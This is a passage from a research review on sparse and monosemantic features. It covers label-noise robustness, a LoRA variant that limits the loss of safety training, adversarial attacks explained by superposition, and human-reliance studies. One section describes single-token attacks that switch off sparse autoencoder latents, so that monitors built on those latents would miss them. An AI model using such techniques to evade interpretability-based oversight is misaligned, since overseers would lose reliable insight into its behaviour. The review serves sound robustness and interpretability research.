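In the experiments so far, the features stayed fixed, but Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned whole image networks, with and without a ReLU that kept the features non-negative. With only 10 percent of the ImageNet-100 training images, the non-negative version was 3.9 points more accurate on new images. It was less accurate on the training images, so it had overfitted less. With wrong labels, its advantage reached 11.9 points.

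For language models, they changed the fine-tuning method LoRA, which adds ABx to a layer's output, where x is the input and A and B are small trained matrices. Their version, MonoLoRA, adds

ReLU(A · ReLU(B · ReLU(x)))

They used both methods to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already had safety training. Further training often weakens this safety training. One task was to classify the sentiment of sentences (SST-2), and the other was to follow general instructions (Dolly). Another model, ShieldGemma, scored the fine-tuned models' answers for harmful content, with lower scores meaning safer answers.

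| Version | Harm score, SST-2 | Task score, SST-2 | Harm score, Dolly | Task score, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.83 | 88.65 | 4.83 | 10.21 |
| LoRA | 7.90 | 92.78 | 6.12 | 14.08 |
| MonoLoRA | 3.53 | 94.84 | 6.04 | 14.48 |

On SST-2, MonoLoRA avoided the loss of safety and improved on the original model. On Dolly, the two methods were nearly equal. MonoLoRA also scored higher on both tasks under a second safety model, but only by 0.6 and 1.2 points.

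This is weak evidence that giving each unit a single meaning protects a model. Zhang and colleagues found that 37 to 46 percent of activations inside the added weights were zero, but they didn't check what any unit meant. The outer ReLU also allows MonoLoRA only to raise a layer's outputs, which could preserve earlier training by limiting how much fine-tuning can change.

### The theory behind the label-noise results

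To explain their results, Zhang and colleagues analysed a tiny example. An input has two features, x₁ and x₂. Each has a 20 percent chance of being zero and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The task is to tell from a single number whether x₁ is larger than x₂. That number is x₁ for a monosemantic unit and x₁ − x₂ for a polysemantic one.

They measured how well a unit separates the two classes by

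J = Δμ / (σ₀σ₁)

where Δμ is the distance between the average values for the two classes, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations within them. With correct labels, J is 6.2 for the monosemantic unit and 10.2 for the polysemantic one. Wrong labels mix the classes, which lowers J for both units but more for the polysemantic one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the monosemantic unit has at least as high a J once 25 percent or more of the labels are wrong.

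However, J depends on the scale of a unit's values. Halving all the values halves Δμ but divides σ₀σ₁ by four, so J doubles even though the classes are no easier to separate. Squaring Δμ removes this dependence and reverses the result. With 40 percent wrong labels, the paper's formulas give a J of about 0.77 for the monosemantic unit and 0.72 for the polysemantic one. With Δμ squared, the values are about 0.06 and 0.11.

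The polysemantic unit is also ideal for this task, because x₁ − x₂ is positive exactly when x₁ is larger. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, zero remains the best cut-off, and a classifier that learns this cut-off makes no mistakes. The theory therefore doesn't explain why sparse features did better.

Zhang and colleagues' larger toy network, with 40 features in 20 dimensions, provides better evidence that monosemantic features make classifiers more robust to noise. Classifiers using polysemantic features were more accurate on clean data, but those using monosemantic features were more accurate when 90 percent of the labels were wrong or the inputs were noisy. In the image classifier trained on ordinary features with 90 percent wrong labels, the strongest feature tended to be more monosemantic for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones. This is only a correlation,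 and it could arise because some classes are easy both to represent with one feature and to classify.

### How small changes add up

In an adversarial attack, someone makes a tiny, carefully chosen change to an input to make the model err. For example, changing an image's pixels by amounts too small to see can make a classifier mistake a truck for a car. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition might be one reason such attacks work.

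As in the earlier example of three arrows in a plane, a layer that reads feature j with a dot product also picks up the active features that overlap with it. If each feature i has activation aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length one, the readout is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features.

Superposition can be nearly harmless under random noise and still help an attacker. Suppose feature j overlaps with 400 others, with dot products of 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker raises each feature with a positive overlap by 0.025 and lowers each one with a negative overlap by the same amount. Each change raises feature j's readout by only 0.0025, but together they raise it by 1. If the signs of the changes were random, most of them would cancel out, and the readout would typically shift by about 0.05.

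A ReLU with a negative bias can remove the small interference between overlapping features on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make the total interference large enough to overcome the bias. In a deep network, the resulting error passes into the next layer, where the attacker can exploit overlaps again.

### Changing superposition in toy models

According to Shi and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks' vulnerability to adversarial attack more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 networks, each with 20 hidden units, to reconstruct 100 features, and varied how often the features were present in the data, from always to a tenth of the time. Rarer features lead to more superposition, as explained earlier, so they could vary superposition without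 changing the size of the network.

They then attacked each network with changes one tenth the length of the average input. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99. The main exception was a dip in vulnerability where features formed pairs of opposite directions. The ReLU removes negative signals, which may help protect such pairs.

Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs being attacked, which could affect the result. Gorton and Lewis argue that this would make them underestimate the link, because when fewer features are active, more ReLUs output zero and an attack has fewer paths through the network.

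They also tested the reverse direction with adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data. At the same feature frequency, the resulting networks stored fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, adversarial training halved the average overlap between features. But these networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

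### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

If attacks exploit superposition, the overlaps between features should predict what a successful attack looks like. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their networks receive evidence for each of several classes, and must compress it into fewer dimensions than there are classes before choosing the class with the most evidence.

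In a simple case, four classes are arranged in two dimensions, with A opposite C and B opposite D. The network's score for A is then the evidence for A minus the evidence for C, and its score for B is the evidence for B minus the evidence for D.

| | Evidence for A, B, C, D | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.60, 0.55, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| After the attack | 0.58, 0.57, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

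The attack changes each input by 0.02. Class A still has the most evidence, but the network now chooses B. Half the effect comes from changing the evidence for C and D, which should not affect a choice between A and B. With four dimensions, the same changes would leave A ahead.

Stevinson and colleagues derived the most effective attack of a given size for such a network. To make it favour class k over class j, the attacker changes the input in the direction

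Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. They then ran a standard attack, which searches for a harmful change step by step without using this formula. The changes it found had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones.

The same theory explains why an attack on one network often works on another. When the classes occurred independently in the data, networks from different training runs arranged them differently, and 5 percent of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data led to nearly the same arrangement in every run, 98 percent transferred.

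Without the compression, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Shi and colleagues point out that this control gives the network more dimensions, so it doesn't test a network of the same width that avoids overlap. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues kept the width fixed and found that the network was less robust when it had to represent more classes.

### Vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the change to the pixels pushed the image towards each class. They compared this with how much each class's output direction overlapped with the direction from the original class to the wrong one. When an attack made the model classify a truck as a car, for example, the score for "ship" rose and the score for "horse" fell. The table shows the correlations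 for CIFAR-10, calculated without the original and wrong classes.

| Width of the narrow layer | Correlation | Accuracy without attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3 |

The overlaps predicted the attacks well when the layer was narrow. Some of this correlation follows from the arithmetic alone, because any attack that moves the last layer's activation from "truck" towards "car" also changes the scores of classes whose directions overlap with that movement. The correlation therefore shows what attacks look like, but it doesn't show that overlap made them easier.

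Shi and colleagues note that robustness to attack stayed low and roughly flat across these models. This suggests that overlap at the output was not the main weakness, since a wider layer should otherwise have helped.

Overlap can matter even in a network without a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues penalized large weights more strongly during training, the number of directions needed to explain 95 percent of the variance in activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So the kind of penalty that protects a classifier from wrong labels might increase interference when applied to a whole network.

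Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but don't claim it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, and in many networks that weakness may be something other than superposition. Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, though their evidence comes mostly from toy models.

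### What adversarial training does to features

If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability in real networks, adversarial training should reduce superposition there too. Gorton and Lewis tested this with versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet to withstand attacks of different sizes. They couldn't measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' activations. The more robust a network was, the more accurately an autoencoder with a given number of active latents could reconstruct its activations.

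Gorton and Lewis say they know of no explanation for this other than reduced superposition, but others are plausible. A robust network might ignore fine detail and so represent fewer features, without storing the rest at wider angles to one another. Reconstruction is also a poor guide to the underlying features, as tests by Korznikov and colleagues showed.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes increases the number of features. They trained networks of different sizes on digits, clothing and small photographs, and counted effective features with the entropy measure described in the section on dropout.

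| Setting | Change in effective features with adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Up to twice as many |
| Ten classes | Up to 60 percent fewer |
| Very narrow one-layer networks | Fewer, even with two classes |
| Wide one-layer networks | More, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18, early layers | Up to 50 percent fewer |
| ResNet-18, late layers | Up to four times as many |

The proposed explanation is that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a network short of capacity must drop some. This fits most of the results, but not all. With three classes, the number of features rose with mild adversarial training and then fell with stronger training. Some networks also had fewer features with two classes than with three.

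These results contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, at least as Bereska and colleagues measure it. They don't show that overlap is harmless, because interference depends on the angles between features, and the measure only counts the features. For example, a layer with 512 units could go from 100 effective features to 200 and still have room to store them all at right angles, without interfering.

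The conflict with Gorton and Lewis may also be smaller than it seems. ImageNet's 1,000 classes put heavy demands on a network as small as ResNet-18, and Bereska and colleagues would expect fewer features under such demands. Nobody seems to have checked this by applying both measures to the same networks. Shi and colleagues conclude that we don't yet know how common or necessary this kind of vulnerability is in deep networks generally.

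### Robust language models and their circuits

In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) tested whether adversarial training also makes a language model easier to explain. Elimadi trained two copies of GPT-2 Small further on the same billion tokens. For one copy, half of the training loss came from attacks on the numbers that represent each token. After training, such attacks raised the loss by 0.36 in that copy and by 1.64 in the other.

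Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the robust copy's activations with 2.65 percent less error than the other copy's. Elimadi then used a task in which a sentence mentions two people and the model has to name the one who receives something. Both copies were right more than 99 percent of the time, but the robust copy had 26 percent fewer active latents at the relevant words (1,196 instead of 1,612).

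Elimadi also looked for circuits in each copy, without using the autoencoders. The table shows how many connections a circuit needed to recover a given share of the model's preference for the right name.

| Share recovered (%) | Ordinary copy | Robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95 | 16,000 | 2,000 |

A rough account of the ordinary copy took fewer connections than one of the robust copy, but a nearly complete account took eight times as many. These numbers are approximate because the search tried only certain circuit sizes. Five other adversarially trained copies were also easier for autoencoders to reconstruct or showed related signs of simpler activations. Every copy that passed Elimadi's robustness checks needed fewer connections than the ordinary copy for a nearly complete account. On a second task, comparing years, the robust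 copy performed noticeably worse.

Using fewer latents therefore didn't always mean having a smaller circuit. The experiment also tested only whether robustness leads to simpler representations, not whether making a model's representations sparser would make it more robust.

### Whether the explanation stays the same

A small change to a model's input can greatly change the latents that supposedly explain the model, even when the model still works correctly. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this on three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They changed one token in a short text, then compared the most active latents at its last token with those for the original text.

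The researchers first tried harmless changes, using another language model to replace a word with a synonym. About 66 to 73 percent of the most active latents stayed the same. None of the individual latents they tracked switched on or off, although these were only the strongest and weakest ones for each text. A monitor that tracks one strong latent might therefore still work when a word is replaced with a synonym, but a list of all active latents would change by almost a third.

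One reason is that many latents are close to the cut-off. Suppose an autoencoder keeps the two latents with the highest scores, and the top three scores are 0.90, 0.51 and 0.50. If the last two scores each move by 0.01 and swap places, the third latent replaces the second, though the activation has hardly changed. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) gives a real example from a TopK autoencoder, in which one latent ranked 128th for a sentence about someone's favourite colour and 205th for a paraphrase. If the autoencoder kept 128 latents, this one would be active for the original sentence but not for the paraphrase. To address such problems, the paper adds a term to the training loss that is meant to keep the order of the latents more stable.

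Li and colleagues then searched for the single token that would change the latents most. In their main test, on Gemma 2 9B, only about 20 to 30 percent of the most active latents stayed the same. Other attacks nearly doubled the overlap with the latents of an unrelated text. When they tried to switch off one strongly active latent, they succeeded about 90 percent of the time. They could also switch off latents with clear published labels. Latents with the lowest scores were almost impossible to switch on, perhaps because many of them were dead.

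In an example from Ahmad and Scheinkman's argument for sparse codes, a pattern still matches after losing half its active units. By that standard, a synonym would leave enough latents for a match, but these attacks would not.

To check whether the model's own representation had changed, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on its activations to detect broad properties, such as whether a request was harmful or a review was positive. The attacks raised the probes' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points, and usually by less than 2.5. So the model still represented the main property of the text, even though the list of latents was very different.

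However, some of the change in the latents may have been correct. The texts had only 5 to 30 tokens, and an attack could replace one with an unrelated word. A good explanation should reflect that word, even though a probe for harmful requests should ignore it. Li and colleagues also asked the models to summarise the attacked texts, and the new words rarely appeared in the summaries, but a model can represent a word without mentioning it.

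The results also don't show that probes are harder to fool, because the researchers chose each token to change the latents, not to fool the probe. A fair comparison would search just as hard for tokens that fool the probe and count only edits that preserve the text's meaning.

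## Whether sparsity helps people judge when to trust a model

An accurate explanation may not help the person who reads it. Few experiments on sparse models have measured whether people follow a model when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Most have measured how much people say they trust a model, or how well they can predict what it will do.

### Feeling trust and relying on a model

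People's stated reliance on an AI system only moderately predicts how often they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between the two, which means that stated reliance accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour.

A better test asks people to decide alone, shows them the model's advice and lets them decide again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas for two scores:

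relative AI reliance = (wrong at first, right after correct advice) / (all cases wrong at first with correct advice)

relative self-reliance = (right at first, still right after wrong advice) / (all cases right at first with wrong advice)

On a yes-or-no task, someone who always follows the model scores 1 and 0, and someone who always ignores it scores 0 and 1. An explanation that helps people judge the model should raise at least one score without lowering the other.

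Higher overall accuracy doesn't show that people have become better at judging when to trust a model, because accuracy can also rise when they simply agree with the model more often. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and an explanation makes people agree with it 10 percentage points more often, whether or not it is right. They gain eight correct answers and lose two. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern with written explanations. Appropriate reliance rose by 2 to 4 points, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 percent) as without them (40.0 percent).

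### Sparse decision layers

Most image classifiers end in a linear layer, which gives each class a score by adding up weighted features. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) replaced only this layer with a sparse one, using a penalty that combines the L1 norm of the weights with their squared size. For ImageNet photographs, the new layer used 20 to 30 of 2,048 features per class, and accuracy fell from 74.0 to 72.2 percent. On a smaller set of photographs of places, accuracy fell from 83.3 to 77.4 percent.

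To test whether people could predict the model, the researchers showed them five features the layer used for an unnamed class, along with their weights. People then chose which of three images fitted the class best. Their choice matched the model's 63 percent of the time with the sparse layer and 36 percent with the dense one. Guessing would give 33 percent. Five features are a much larger share of what a sparse layer uses than of what a dense layer uses, which probably explains part of the gap. This is an advantage of sparsity, but it doesn't mean each feature was easier to understand.

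People could also recognise what had misled the model. In more than 30 percent of the sparse classifier's mistakes, setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer. People shown these images said 71 percent of the time that the feature behind the wrong answer was present, compared with 17 percent for a random feature. However, the researchers had already picked out the mistakes, so this doesn't test whether people would have noticed them.

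### Concept bottleneck models

The features in a sparse decision layer have no names, but a concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then calculates its answer from them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes such models for grading knee x-rays and for identifying birds from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

Suppose a model distinguishes two species, the Savannah sparrow and Le Conte's sparrow, using three concepts that are each 0 or 1. A positive score means Savannah:

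score = 2 × striped chest + 1 × white throat − 2 × warm-coloured chest − 1.5

A photograph shows a bird with a striped chest and a white throat, but the model does not detect the stripes. The score is 0 + 1 − 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the model predicts Le Conte's. A user who sees the stripes can set the stripes concept to 1, which raises the score to 1.5 and changes the prediction to Savannah.

Checking concepts this way is practical only if there are few of them. The human studies in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) found an upper limit of 32 concepts, far fewer than many concept-based methods use.

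### What a concept's name can hide

The weighted sum explains the answer only if each concept's score carries no information beyond what the concept's name describes. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed how this can fail in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained one network to score whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, and a second network to predict from those two scores alone whether the digit was odd or even. None of the images showed a 4 or a 5, so the correct concept labels were always "no" and gave no information about the answer. The second network was still right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

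This is possible because the scores can fall between 0 and 1. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so a 9 might score 0.05 as a "4" while a 0 scores 0.001, and the second network can use that difference. Researchers call this leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that it persisted when they trained the concepts before the final task, added spare units for missing concepts or removed correlations between concepts. Even concepts limited to 0 or 1 can carry unintended information if there are enough of them.

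*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" to help predict "male". A user who corrected "young" could change the prediction for reasons unrelated to age.

One test for leakage is to shuffle the concept labels between images and retrain the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the images, so a model that still classifies well must be getting its information some other way. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports strong leakage in a design that needs no human concept labels, and no sign of it in a newer design. However, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that preventing leakage by limiting a model to its concepts can make it much less accurate.

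### The Clarity metric

In a study from January 2026, Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, proposed a single score for sparse concept bottleneck models:

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

S is sparsity, the share of concepts that are inactive for an image. P is precision, the share of active concepts that are correct according to human labels, and A is the model's accuracy. The score is a harmonic mean, like the steering score in AxBench, so one low value lowers it a lot. The table compares two of their models on photographs of birds.

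| Source of concepts | Accuracy (%) | Sparsity (%) | Precision (%) | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General image-and-text model | 83.2 | 83.7 | 15.3 | 0.33 |
| Predictor trained on concept labels | 77.5 | 96.6 | 53.8 | 0.72 |

The first model was more accurate even though about 85 percent of its active concepts were wrong. Its concepts evidently help separate the species, but their names would mislead a person who read them.

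To test whether Clarity matches human judgement, Panousis and Marcos recruited 50 people online. Each person rated 30 cases from a pool of 800, which combined 100 bird images with eight models. For each case, they saw the active concepts and how much each contributed to the model's answer, then rated how likely the model was to be right, from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). Each model's trust score was its average rating.

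| Measure | Correlation with trust score |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
| Precision | 0.94 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 |

Sparsity alone correlated only moderately with trust, and with eight models the correlation was not statistically significant. A version of Clarity without sparsity also had a correlation of 0.97. People therefore seem to have responded mainly to whether the concepts were correct, not to how few there were.

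Eight models are also too few to show that Clarity is better than precision alone. Models trained on concept labels had an average trust score of 0.79, while those that used the general image-and-text model averaged −0.03. Any measure that clearly separates these two groups will correlate strongly with trust.

The study doesn't show whether Clarity leads to correct reliance. Panousis and Marcos report average ratings for each model, although they could have checked how often people's ratings matched whether the model was right on each image. People were rating how likely the model was to be right, so good judges would have given higher ratings to more accurate models. The average ratings were instead negatively correlated with accuracy, although this could be due to chance. On this evidence, Clarity measures how convincing people find an explanation.

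### Visible models with few inputs

Much larger experiments have tested whether people use a model better when it is simple and its workings are visible. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four randomised experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model.

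Some people had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some could see the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments and weights that made the predictions essentially the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

The first experiment, with 1,250 people, had three main results:

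- People were best at predicting the model's output when it had two inputs and visible weights.
- On ordinary apartments, they followed this model no more closely than the hidden model with eight inputs. They would have made better estimates by simply accepting the predictions.
- Seeing the weights made people worse at correcting a large error. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the weights stayed closer to that price than people who didn't.

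People also reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-input model than in the hidden eight-input one, but they didn't follow it more. This is another case in which people's stated trust didn't match their behaviour.

A second experiment with lower prices gave similar results. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the unusual apartment, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The warning improved people's estimates and removed most of the disadvantage of seeing the weights.

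Using fewer inputs made it easier for people to predict a visible model's output, but had no strong effect on whether they noticed its errors. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) also reports that the number of features in an explanation had no detectable effect on people's ability to pick the more accurate of two models.

These were mostly simple tasks for people without special expertise, and the inputs to the price model were ordinary facts about apartments. Features inside a neural network are harder to understand, so without a test, there is little reason to expect better results from them.

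### Letting people correct the concepts

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested reliance more directly with 705 people. People classified ten emails as fraudulent or legitimate in one study, and ten photographs as one of two sparrow species in the other. The models used six concepts and were right on eight of the ten items. The table shows the percentage of items that people classified correctly.

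| Help from the model | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Answer only | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and concepts that people can change | 83 | 83 |

Letting people see or change the concepts did not significantly improve their overall accuracy compared with showing them only the model's answer. Someone who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 80 percent.

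For emails that the model got wrong, people were right 68 percent of the time when they saw the concepts and 55 percent when they saw only the model's answer. People need this kind of improvement to rely on a model correctly. But it did not recur with the birds, where the averages imply about 50 percent with concepts and 55 percent without, a difference that was not significant.

People generally used the controls sensibly. With the birds, they changed 33 percent of wrongly detected concepts and only 5 percent of correct ones. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Excluding these people raised accuracy on the birds to 86 percent, significantly higher than with the answer alone, and raised accuracy on the model's mistakes from 60 to 65 percent. This may be because the people who used the controls were more careful, although the same exclusion made no such difference with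 the emails.

Overall trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three kinds of help in either study. Ratings alone would therefore have missed the better handling of wrong answers in the email study.

An earlier study of experts suggests that concepts can encourage too much trust. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who saw concepts but couldn't change them agreed with the model 81 percent of the time, though it was right only about 70 percent of the time, so they must have accepted a wrong answer in at least 11 percent of cases. Experts who could change the concepts agreed with the model's first answer 66 percent of the time and were more accurate. Bogani and colleagues point out that the study had no group that worked without a model and no group that saw only the model's answer, so the effect of the concepts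 is unclear.

Neither of these studies compared a few concepts with many. They test whether named concepts help, not whether sparsity does.

### Finding mistakes with sparse features

Wong and colleagues also used a sparse layer to examine a classifier for toxic comments. Other researchers had trained the classifier not to treat words for religions and other identities as signs of toxicity, but the sparse layer showed that it now treated them as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments changed the classification to "non-toxic" 74 percent of the time with the sparse layer and 62 percent with the original dense one. The original model therefore had the same fault, but it was harder to see.

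Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a tool that uses sparse autoencoders to find such faults. It ranks latents by how often the classifier is wrong on the texts that activate them. A user can look for latents linked to a particular mistake, such as labelling science news as business news.

Five doctoral students who worked on interpretability used the tool for 30 minutes each. They liked the rankings, but some latents had no clear meaning. Because they saw only short snippets of text, they sometimes couldn't tell whether the classifier or the data set's label was wrong. The researchers interviewed the students but had no comparison group and did not measure how many mistakes the students found.

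*Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to detect when a model had outlined a tumour badly on a scan. When the model failed, fewer latents tended to activate, and they activated more weakly. A classifier trained on the latents detected failures better than methods based on the model's output, such as its confidence. Two radiologists agreed with the labels of a selection of latents, but people couldn't interpret some of the most predictive ones. Because the classifier finds the failures, this result doesn't show that doctors would notice more of them by looking at the latents.

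*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found six studies of explanations based on medical concepts. In the largest, with 46 participants, clinicians judged the explanations useful in 75 percent of cases. In another, interactive concept explanations helped seven radiologists score prostate scans more accurately. These results are promising, but the samples are small and the studies don't isolate the effect of sparsity.

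The human ratings of latents described earlier test whether people can recognise what activates a latent, and the specialist audits test whether experts can find hidden behaviour. Neither shows whether a model's users would know when to reject its answers. No published experiment, in medicine or elsewhere, seems to have tested whether people who see sparse autoencoder latents catch more of a model's mistakes than people who see a dense explanation or none.
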